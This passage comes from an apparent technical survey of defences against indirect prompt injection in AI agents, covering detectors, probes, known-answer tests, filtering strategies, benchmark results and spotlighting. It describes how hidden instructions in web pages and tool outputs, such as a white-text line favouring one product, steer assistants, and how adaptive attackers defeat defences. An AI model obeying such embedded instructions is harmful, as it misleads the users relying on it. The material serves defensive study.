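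Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card describes a new training penalty for extreme outputs on harmless prompts, meant to reduce the classifier's false alarms on text unlike its training data. Meta also modified the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, so that extra spaces or broken-up words are less likely to disguise an attack.

A classifier's training examples strongly affect what it learns. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on documents from two question-answering datasets. They left 40% of the documents clean and inserted an instruction at the start, middle or end of the others, so that the classifier would not learn to look in only one place. They also trained larger language models to answer "yes" or "no". The software compares the scores that such a model gives the two words as its next word.

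A classifier of this type receives only the text, not the user's request, so it gives a setup command the same score whether or not the user's task needs it.

### Probes on a model's internal states

Detectors can also find embedded instructions by examining a language model's internal computations as it processes the text. The model does this in a series of stages called layers, typically dozens. Each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. This vector encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

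A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that reads one hidden state. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*), where *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the hidden state, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until examples with an embedded instruction score high and the others score low.

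Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on the hidden state of the last token before the agent starts its reply, just after it receives a tool's output. They trained one probe for each layer and compared them on held-out examples. Most layers did almost equally well, so they chose one near the middle of the model.

Such a probe takes very little extra compute, because the agent computes its hidden states anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum. But it requires access to those hidden states, which a company has only if it runs the model itself. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic uses probes to screen tool outputs in many of its products.

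A probe can learn any difference between examples with embedded instructions and examples without them. In the usual training data, embedded instructions appear at predictable points in a conversation and make the tool's output longer, so a probe can score well by tracking position and length. To prevent this, Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with two harmless examples. One was the same moment in the same task without the embedded instruction, and the other had a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Probes trained on these examples raised far fewer false alarms.

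InstructDetector, a system that Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, uses more of the model's internal activity. It runs in five steps:

1. The software gives the retrieved text to a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, before the assistant reads it.
2. It records the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer.
3. It pairs the text with the reply "Sure", a typical response to an instruction, and computes the *gradients*. These measure how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply.
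4. It combines the hidden state with the gradients from a middle layer and passes them to a small neural network, which decides whether the text contains an instruction.
5. It removes any document that the network flags.

The third step is based on the idea that "Sure" is a natural reply to an order but an odd one to an encyclopedia article, and that the gradients reflect the difference. Wen and colleagues needed only 200 examples to train the small network, but the method takes far more compute than a linear probe because it needs an extra run through an 8-billion-parameter model and a second pass to compute the gradients.

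The network was trained on encyclopedia articles with and without an inserted instruction. It therefore learned to detect instructions in general, with little in its training to distinguish benign ones, so it might well flag a recipe.

Other probes compare a model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text. A large shift suggests that the text has changed what the model takes its task to be. TaskTracker, which Wen and colleagues used for comparison, works this way.

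### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the software gives a language model a trivial task, followed by the suspect text, and checks whether the model completes the task. If it doesn't, something in the text probably interfered.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use the task of repeating a random string of seven characters, the *secret key*, while ignoring everything after it. The software draws the key at random, so the author of a web page can't know it in advance. In symbols, let *g* be the model, *d* the instruction to repeat the key, *k* the key and *x* the suspect text. The software runs *g* on *d* followed by *x*, and applies this rule:

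- If *k* appears in the output, *x* is clean.
- If *k* does not appear in the output, *x* is contaminated.

An ordinary model is not ideal for this test. If it is good at ignoring embedded instructions, it will repeat the key even when the text contains an instruction, so the test will not flag the text. The model may also fail to repeat the key after harmless text, which causes a false alarm.

DataSentinel therefore trains the model to be *easier* to mislead. This is safe because the model has no tools and no contact with the user, and the software only checks its output for the key. The training uses a measure called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the key. A model that gives the key a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training minimises this quantity:

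−(average loss on contaminated texts) + *β* × (average loss on clean texts)

The minus sign rewards the model for leaving out the key when the text contains an embedded instruction. The second term rewards it for repeating the key when the text is clean, and *β* sets the balance between the two.

Liu and colleagues also wanted the detector to catch adaptive attackers, so the training alternates between two steps. First, the software revises the contaminated texts to make them harder for the current detector to catch while still misdirecting the assistant. Then it retrains the detector on the revised texts.

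The test works only if the text contains an instruction for the model to follow. Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel less effective when the attacker's task was the same as the user's, because the attacker can then change the result with misleading data alone. The claim about the auditor is this kind of data, so it would give a model no reason to omit the key.

### A model that applies written rules

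The most flexible detectors use a language model to judge the text. The simplest version prompts the model to say whether a document contains an embedded instruction, without defining what counts as one. AgentWatcher gives the model explicit criteria (its rules are listed in the previous section), along with the user's task and the agent's proposed action.

Long documents make this judgement slower and less reliable, so AgentWatcher first narrows the text to the passages that most influenced the agent. It finds them using *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The model gives every earlier token a weight, and those with higher weights contribute more. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which assign their weights separately.

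Wang and colleagues run an attribution model over the user's task, the retrieved text and the agent's action, in that order. The attribution model can be the agent's own model or, if the agent's developer doesn't have access to its internals, a separate one. The software then calculates an influence score for each token of the retrieved text:

*A*(*i*) = [1 / (*L* × *H* × *n*)] × Σ*ₗ* Σ*ₕ* Σ*ⱼ* *α*(*l*, *h*, *i*, *j*)

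In this formula, *α*(*l*, *h*, *i*, *j*) is the attention from token *j* of the action to token *i* of the retrieved text, in head *h* of layer *l*. The sums run over all *L* layers, all *H* heads in each layer and all *n* tokens of the action. *A*(*i*) is therefore the average attention from the action to token *i*.

Scores for single tokens are noisy. Models tend to gather the content of a sentence in a few tokens, such as the full stop, and later tokens then attend to these and largely skip the words themselves. A malicious sentence can therefore have one token with a high score and many with low ones. AgentWatcher deals with this in three steps:

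1. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the text and averages the scores inside the window at each position.
2. It takes the window with the highest average and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 tokens after it. The larger share goes before the window because the full stop comes at the end of a sentence.
3. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap.

The judging model receives at most three passages of up to 210 tokens each, or 630 tokens in total, however long the original text is. If the text has fewer than 630 tokens, the model receives all of it. The detector forms the passages around the most influential tokens, whereas cutting the text at fixed points could split an instruction between two pieces.

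The judging model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, then receives the passages, the rules, the agent's action and a one-sentence description of the user's task. It writes a short explanation, which often cites rules by number, and ends with either "No" or "Yes", followed in the case of "Yes" by the exact text of the suspected instruction. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an embedded instruction. For the examples with an instruction, the reward depended on how closely the quoted text matched it, so a "Yes" with the wrong passage received no reward.

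Suppose the accounting page has 3,000 tokens, and the assistant has drafted a summary that puts program B first because of the white line. The attribution model processes the user's request, the page and the draft. If the attention scores reflect what influenced the draft, a window near the end of the white line will score highly, and the line will be in one of the three passages. The judging model then receives about a fifth of the page. It should answer "Yes" and quote the white line, because the rules cover text that calls special attention to particular information.

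A single AgentWatcher check takes 8.2 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only when the agent is about to do something risky. For an agent that writes software, they suggest skipping the check when it reads files or runs tests, but running it before the agent executes system commands or uses passwords. Writing a summary would not normally count as risky, so in practice the assistant might never run the check.

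### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test gives the text to a model and checks how the model responds. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes one such test, called CheckTool. Before an agent uses a tool's output, the software shows that output to a language model. If the model responds by trying to call a tool, such as one that sends email, something in the text probably prompted the call. Otherwise, the software treats the output as safe.

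Yu and colleagues use CheckTool as a backup to a stricter method, ParseData. Before the agent calls a tool, the software prompts a model to specify the expected data, its format and its limits. The software then extracts only the data that fits. For example, if the agent needs an email address from a contact record, the software passes on only text in the form of an address and leaves out any instruction in the notes field. This can't work when the agent is summarizing a text, because it needs the whole text.

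CheckTool would not flag the line of white text on the accounting page, because that line is meant to change the summary, not to trigger a tool call. It might flag a guide with instructions to run a setup command, even if the user wants the agent to follow the guide.

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, which can in principle catch instructions that involve no tool. It works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. IntentGuard starts this reasoning with a prompt to list every instruction the model intends to follow, and has the model revise the list at the end. It then searches for the source of each listed instruction by sliding a window across the input and comparing the words. If the best match is in retrieved content, IntentGuard flags the instruction.

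This approach ignores imperatives that the model does not plan to act on. Kang and colleagues give the example of a professor's email about how to submit homework. A detector of instruction-like text would flag the email unnecessarily. IntentGuard would flag the white line if the model listed it among its instructions, but would miss it if the line influenced the summary without being listed.

### Blocking the item or cutting out the passage

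The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the whole item. Wen and colleagues do this with InstructDetector, and CheckTool can return an error in place of the tool's output. Blocking the item keeps the embedded instruction away from the assistant but also removes the rest of the content, so the user who wanted a comparison of accounting programs gets no summary.

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that this amounts to a denial of service, because the user's task fails. Anyone who can add a line to a shared document could make it unreadable to the assistant. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested an agent with Prompt Guard 2 as a filter. With the filter, fewer attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 64% to 43%.

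Cutting out only the suspect passage preserves the rest. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of doing this:

- *Segmentation* divides the document into sentences and runs the detector on each one. The software discards the sentences that the detector flags and joins the others back together.
- *Extraction* uses a model trained to copy out the embedded instruction. The copy may contain small errors, so the software finds the longest stretch of text that the copy and the document have in common, and deletes that stretch from the document.

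Segmentation removed more instructions overall, but extraction was better at removing those at the end of a document, where instructions were most effective. Segmentation reuses the detector, so it needs no additional model. However, it classifies each sentence separately, so it can miss an instruction split across several sentences that each look harmless.

Rennervate, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, works at a finer scale, token by token. It uses attention to score how likely each token is to belong to an embedded instruction, then averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens to smooth out errors. It deletes every token that remains suspicious, but reports an attack only if enough of them occur in a row, so that a few stray tokens don't raise an alarm.

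On the accounting page, a perfect cut would remove only the white line and leave the review, including its false safety rating. The user would then not see that the page's author had tried to manipulate the assistant, which might have made them doubt the rating. An assistant can avoid this by telling the user about the cut.

### Warning the user

In *alert mode*, IntentGuard asks the user to confirm an instruction from retrieved content before the model acts on it. In *recovery mode*, it masks the passage containing the instruction and runs the model again without involving the user. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a detector should stop the agent and warn the user.

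Asking the user helps when an instruction might be legitimate. For example, a user may want the agent to complete every task listed in an email. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to state explicitly that the email is trusted, and a confirmation request lets the user do so. However, every false alarm interrupts the user.

### Sending the item to a second check

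Many companies use *two-stage screening*. A fast first filter that takes little compute, such as a probe or a small classifier, checks every tool output. Only the outputs it flags go to a slower check that takes more compute, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. The first filter doesn't block anything, so a false alarm at this stage only leads to one additional check.

According to Kale and Vishwanath, the slow detector used for a follow-up check takes about one second per item. Suppose an agent service handles a million tool outputs, of which 1% contain an embedded instruction. Running the slow detector on all of them would take a million seconds, or about 278 hours of computing time. If a first filter flags every attack and 1% of the harmless outputs, it sends 10,000 attacks and 9,900 false alarms to the slow detector, which then takes 19,900 seconds, or about five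 and a half hours, to check them.

The operator controls how many outputs the first filter flags by setting its threshold. In one method that Kale and Vishwanath tested, the operator runs the filter on ordinary outputs and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This needs no examples of attacks, so a company can do it with its own traffic before anyone has attacked the service.

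Lowering the first filter's threshold sends more items to the second check and catches more attacks. The second check can correct the first filter's false alarms but not its misses. If the first filter catches 95% of attacks and the second check recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

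## How accurate are the detectors, and what do they miss?

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the text it checks. PIGuard, a small trained classifier, caught 95% of the embedded instructions in one test and 2% in another. ProtectAI v2, a similar classifier, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 67% of the harmless tool outputs in a simulated customer-service system. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, reported these results after retesting fifteen published detectors.

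A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because lowering a detector's threshold raises both. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of harmless items, then report the detection rate. Another common measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

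The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector performs poorly at the low false alarm rates that operators need. When Liu gave a detector called Sheltron the user's request along with the tool output, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### Scores that don't carry over

Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, to get text like what agents really read. Both benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attack, so every output was certain to be harmless, then inserted known attacks and ran the calls again. The third test set was BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted into them.

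The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The false alarm columns use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo. A task counts as blocked if the detector flagged at least one of the task's harmless outputs. The last three columns give the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
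|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

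PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a short message confirming a password update. Most tasks involve several tool outputs, so a false alarm rate of 30% per output blocked about 60% of the tasks.

Liu compared the detectors' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The detectors that raised the most false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench (τ = 0.67). The rankings by attacks caught were much less consistent, with values between 0.01 and 0.31, none statistically significant. A company can therefore learn a good deal about a detector's false alarms by testing it on similar tool outputs, but a high detection rate on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the detector will catch attacks on the company's own agent.

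The detectors' training explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA items, which accounts for its success on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 texts and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on an attack's text did not help it detect that text inside a product record. The developers of Horizon-Labs trained it on tool outputs with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in the five training sources checked.

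Detection rates also varied with the attack's purpose. Some instructions in BIPIA ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method Liu tested caught more than 20%. Other instructions change how the assistant answers the user's own question, like the white line on the accounting page. Sheltron caught 87% of those, but a general-purpose language model that Liu had prompted to look for unrequested actions caught 1%.

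### Long documents

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher and several other detectors on LongBench, a benchmark of long-text tasks. In its GovReport tasks, a model summarises long government reports. The model under attack was Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. "Direct" attacks contain only the instruction, and "combined" attacks add several well-known persuasion techniques. The usefulness score measures summary quality when there is no attack.

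| Defence | Usefulness score | Direct attacks that succeeded | Combined attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.31 | 86% | 89% |
| PromptArmor | 0.31 | 85% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.31 | 86% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 0.31 | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.31 | 23% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 0.07 | 12% | 4% |
| AgentWatcher | 0.31 | 6% | 0% |

Prompt Guard did not reduce the success of direct attacks on these reports, and PIGuard reduced it only slightly. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to find and remove embedded instructions, did no better. DataSentinel stopped most attacks but lowered the usefulness score from 0.31 to 0.07. That score is measured on reports with no attack in them, so DataSentinel must have been flagging harmless text. On another LongBench task, finding the right passage in a collection, it lowered the score from a perfect 1.00 to 0.08.

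The three detectors that stopped most attacks did better on the combined attacks. An instruction that uses persuasion techniques is easier to tell from the report around it than a plainly worded request is.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of earlier detectors partly to the length of the text, so they designed AgentWatcher to pass only the most influential passages to the model that judges them. But when they removed this step and gave the judging model the whole report, the results on GovReport were the same, 6% and 0%. AgentWatcher's advantage on these reports must therefore come from something else, probably its use of a language model that reasons from written rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which came second among the detectors that kept the summaries useful, is also a language model that applies a written policy. Narrowing the text did help on some other tasks, such as those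 with long computer programs, where it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 10% to 3%.

### Shortcuts

Some detectors score well on tests by learning something other than how to recognise an embedded instruction. Kale and Vishwanath showed this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Researchers usually test a probe on AgentDojo conversations, comparing moments when the agent has just read an embedded instruction with other moments in the same conversations.

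Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that used only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the length of the prompt and the tool outputs. It used neither the text nor the model's hidden states. Its AUROC on the usual test was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of real probes. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a probe detects the embedded instruction itself.

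The researchers checked how much the probes relied on such cues by testing them on three harmless cases from the same point in the same task: the *clean twin* (the conversation without the embedded instruction), the look-alike (a harmless notice in the attack's formatting) and an ordinary instruction to a person. They also removed the formatting from some attacks to see whether the probes still caught them.

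They then trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table shows the median share of each type of case that the probes flagged at the default threshold, across six open models. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data, but most of the test tasks did not.

| Case | Standard probe, familiar | New probe, familiar | Standard probe, unfamiliar | New probe, unfamiliar |
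|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a person (harmless) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new training removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. In unfamiliar ones, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes missed 42% of the unformatted attacks. Results also varied by model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the new probes caught clearly more attacks than the standard ones on two of the six models and about as many or slightly fewer on three. On the sixth, Qwen3.5, both types caught few attacks.

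The choice of threshold can matter more than the training data. Kale and Vishwanath also counted only the attacks that had fooled the agent, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of normal outputs from the training applications. In unfamiliar applications, the new probes caught 82% of these attacks and the standard ones 80%. When they set the threshold on the unfamiliar application's own traffic instead, the standard probes caught 87% and the new ones 74%. A threshold that strict already excludes most of the clean twins, so the shortcut does less damage.

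In familiar applications, the new probes reached 95% at the first of these thresholds, compared with 79% for the standard ones. Most of that gain came from a better way of fitting the classifier, since the same classifier reached 91% without the matched examples. The matched examples helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

All of these experiments used AgentDojo, which repeats details such as the attacker's bank account or email address across many attacks. A probe could learn to recognise those details in the familiar applications.

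### Claims of authority

A detector that reads only the retrieved text lacks some of the facts that determine whether a request is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Prompt Guard on all 8,400 emails from their paired test. They counted an email as an attack if it claimed the assistant had permission to reply. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59.

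The test is hard for these classifiers because neither version of the email contains the override phrases that Meta trained them to find. A classifier trained differently could probably learn to spot claims of permission, but it still couldn't tell a false claim from a true one.

Training a model to resist embedded instructions can make it worse at reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models about 4,300 emails containing human-written attacks and asked them to summarize the emails and raise an alert for anything suspicious. Neither model carried out the attacks. Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 89.8% of the emails, but SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist embedded instructions, did so for only 54.6%.

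### Current models on real web pages

Most of these tests used attacks that researchers wrote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected real ones from pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, kept each embedded instruction unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a second copy without the instruction. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with instructions from live websites.

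The researchers asked sixteen models whether each of 18,350 test pages contained an embedded instruction. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. The table gives results for pages in HTML. Its detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates, given that half of the pages contained an attack.

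| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 11% | 1.4% |

The strongest general-purpose models found nearly all of the attacks but flagged between a seventh and a quarter of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged pages less readily and missed about a fifth of the attacks.

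BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage over the other models because its training and test pages came from the same collection process. Liu's results suggest that it would be less accurate on other material. The detection rates may also be too high for all the models. The live pages entered the collection only if Perplexity's existing classifier had flagged them or they matched one of 25 text patterns, and a panel of three models, including GPT-5.5, then had to agree that they contained an attack. The benchmark therefore excludes attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed.

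The models also missed more attacks when they received a page as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, even though the full instruction was still there. The detection rate fell by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for some less blatant types, including preference overrides, which tell the assistant what to favour. The hidden line on the accounting page is a preference override, and many assistants would receive that page as extracted text.

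Chen and colleagues also gave fifteen of the models an ordinary task on each attacked page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the embedded instruction, the model had flagged it as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. A model that can recognise an embedded instruction may still follow it while working on something else, which is a reason to run detection as a separate step.

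### Attackers who revise their text

The detection rates so far all come from fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to the detector would lower them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

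Some newer models resist repeated attacks better than others. In a retest on 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues attacked seven current or recent models, starting with the instruction found on the real page and revising it after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all. The original instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revision, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

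The attacks succeeded much more often when they aimed only to change the assistant's answer, such as the content of a summary. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 41% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 8% of those that aimed to change something in an application, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

Anthropic has published figures for its own products in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attackers' success rates when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

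The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports better results for a later model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both tests measured the whole system, so the results reflect the model's own resistance as well as any detector. The figures for Opus 4.6 come closest to showing what safeguards add, which is that they stopped some persistent attackers but let more than half through.

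### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare enough. Let *r* be the share of items that contain an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is:

*rd* / [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl works out to about 8 pages in a million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, which would be a good result in most of the tests above. The table shows what it would flag in a million items at different attack rates.

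| Attacks per million items | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | about 8 | about 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

At the rate found in the web archive, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct. At one minute per flag, reviewers would spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to find eight attacks. They would also see so many false alarms between attacks that they might start dismissing flags by habit. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below 8 in a million, and none of these tests comes close to demonstrating a rate that low.

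At an attack rate of 1%, about half of the flags would be correct, and a review queue would be far more worthwhile. Kale and Vishwanath assumed this rate in their cost estimates, noting that it is higher than estimates for web pages but close to an estimate for job applications. The right rate for a particular assistant is hard to know, because the web count is a lower bound and an assistant does not visit pages at random. A shopping assistant, for example, may spend much of its time on pages whose owners have a reason to influence it.

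Perplexity's classifier, which runs in a working product, flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. BrowseSafe++ added a sample of pages that matched its text patterns and removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957 pages. A panel of models judged that only 58,036 of these (5.3%) contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. That percentage includes the pattern matches, so it does not measure the classifier's own accuracy. But even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, only about a tenth of its flags would have been correct.

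### The case for a cheap first filter

A detector whose flags are nearly all wrong can still be useful as a first screen. In the example with 8 attacks per million items, it flags only about 10,000 items, which include nearly all of the attacks. A slower detector that takes one second per item could check these in under three hours, instead of the 278 hours it would need for all million.

If the second detector also had a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100, which people could review in less than two hours. But the errors are probably related, since a tutorial about prompt injection might mislead both detectors, so more than 100 would remain.

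The cost savings are just as large. Chen and colleagues estimate that BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading general-purpose models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. Checking a million pages with one of those models would therefore cost between about $19,000 and $181,000. If BrowseSafe-Guard screened the pages first and the general-purpose model checked only the ones it flagged, the total would fall to between about $440 and $2,600. This assumes that nearly all of the pages are harmless and that BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flags 1.4% of them, its false alarm rate on HTML.

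These savings depend on the first filter raising few false alarms. At the default threshold and a 1% attack rate, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes would send 315,000 of every million outputs from familiar applications to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. The probes trained with matched examples would send 74,000, taking about 21 hours.

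## Does labelling retrieved content as untrusted help?

Labels make an assistant less likely to follow embedded instructions, but a persistent attacker can usually still get past them. A *provenance label* records where text came from and how much the system trusts it. It covers everything from an outside source, whereas a detector has to find the suspicious passage. Developers can add labels when they pass retrieved text to a model. A web page's own code can also serve as a label, and some publishers write notices addressed to AI systems.

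### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for developers to mark retrieved text. In each, software changes the text before the model receives it, and the developer adds an instruction that explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

| Mode | What the software does | How "Program B is fast" would look |
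|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the whole document | <<Program B is fast>> |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a special character | Program^B^is^fast |
| Encoding | Converts the text to a code such as base64 | UHJvZ3JhbSBCIGlzIGZhc3Q= |

On the accounting page, datamarking would work as follows:

1. The software extracts the page's text, including the white line.
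2. It replaces every space in the text with the marking character.
3. It adds an instruction to summarise the document, along with an explanation that the character appears between all of the document's words and that the model should take no instructions from them.
4. The model receives the white line with a mark in every gap, just like the prices and features around it.

Delimiters mark a retrieved page as untrusted only at its start and end, which may be thousands of tokens from an instruction hidden in white text. Datamarking repeats the mark at every word.

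Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested spotlighting on models from 2022 and 2023. They wrote 1,000 documents, each with an embedded instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%.

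Datamarking didn't affect the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding badly lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled it well. The team therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advised against fixed delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the document.

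The software can make marks harder to imitate by choosing a new random one for every request. If it picks five characters from a set of 20, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible marks, and whoever writes a web page has to do so before the software picks one.

The test counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer, so a model that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as having resisted. The white line on the accounting page is an instruction to write a normal summary with a different emphasis, so these results are little evidence of how well spotlighting would work against it.

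### Later tests of spotlighting

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. The team at Google DeepMind used three automated methods to write attacks that tried to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number. Without a defence, the best attack from each method succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases. The team then added spotlighting by inserting a special token after every eight characters of retrieved text. Attacks written for the undefended model succeeded in 13%, 18% and 75% of cases, depending on the method. When the methods could adapt to spotlighting, the success rates were between 65% and 82%.

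Results also varied between models. On the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 3% or less, but the model often returned an empty answer instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to repeat these tests for every new model.

It isn't clear that spotlighting works as a label. Hines and colleagues said they did not know why it helped, but suspected the marks made the boundary between instructions and data more obvious to the model. Shi and colleagues found that their version worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to read them as an instruction. They therefore expected it to be less effective in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

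Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Separate frequencies kept ordinary speech from interfering with the controls, but some people learned to imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting is like the separate frequencies, and the team saw no straightforward way to give current language models a second channel.

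### Training a model to rank its sources

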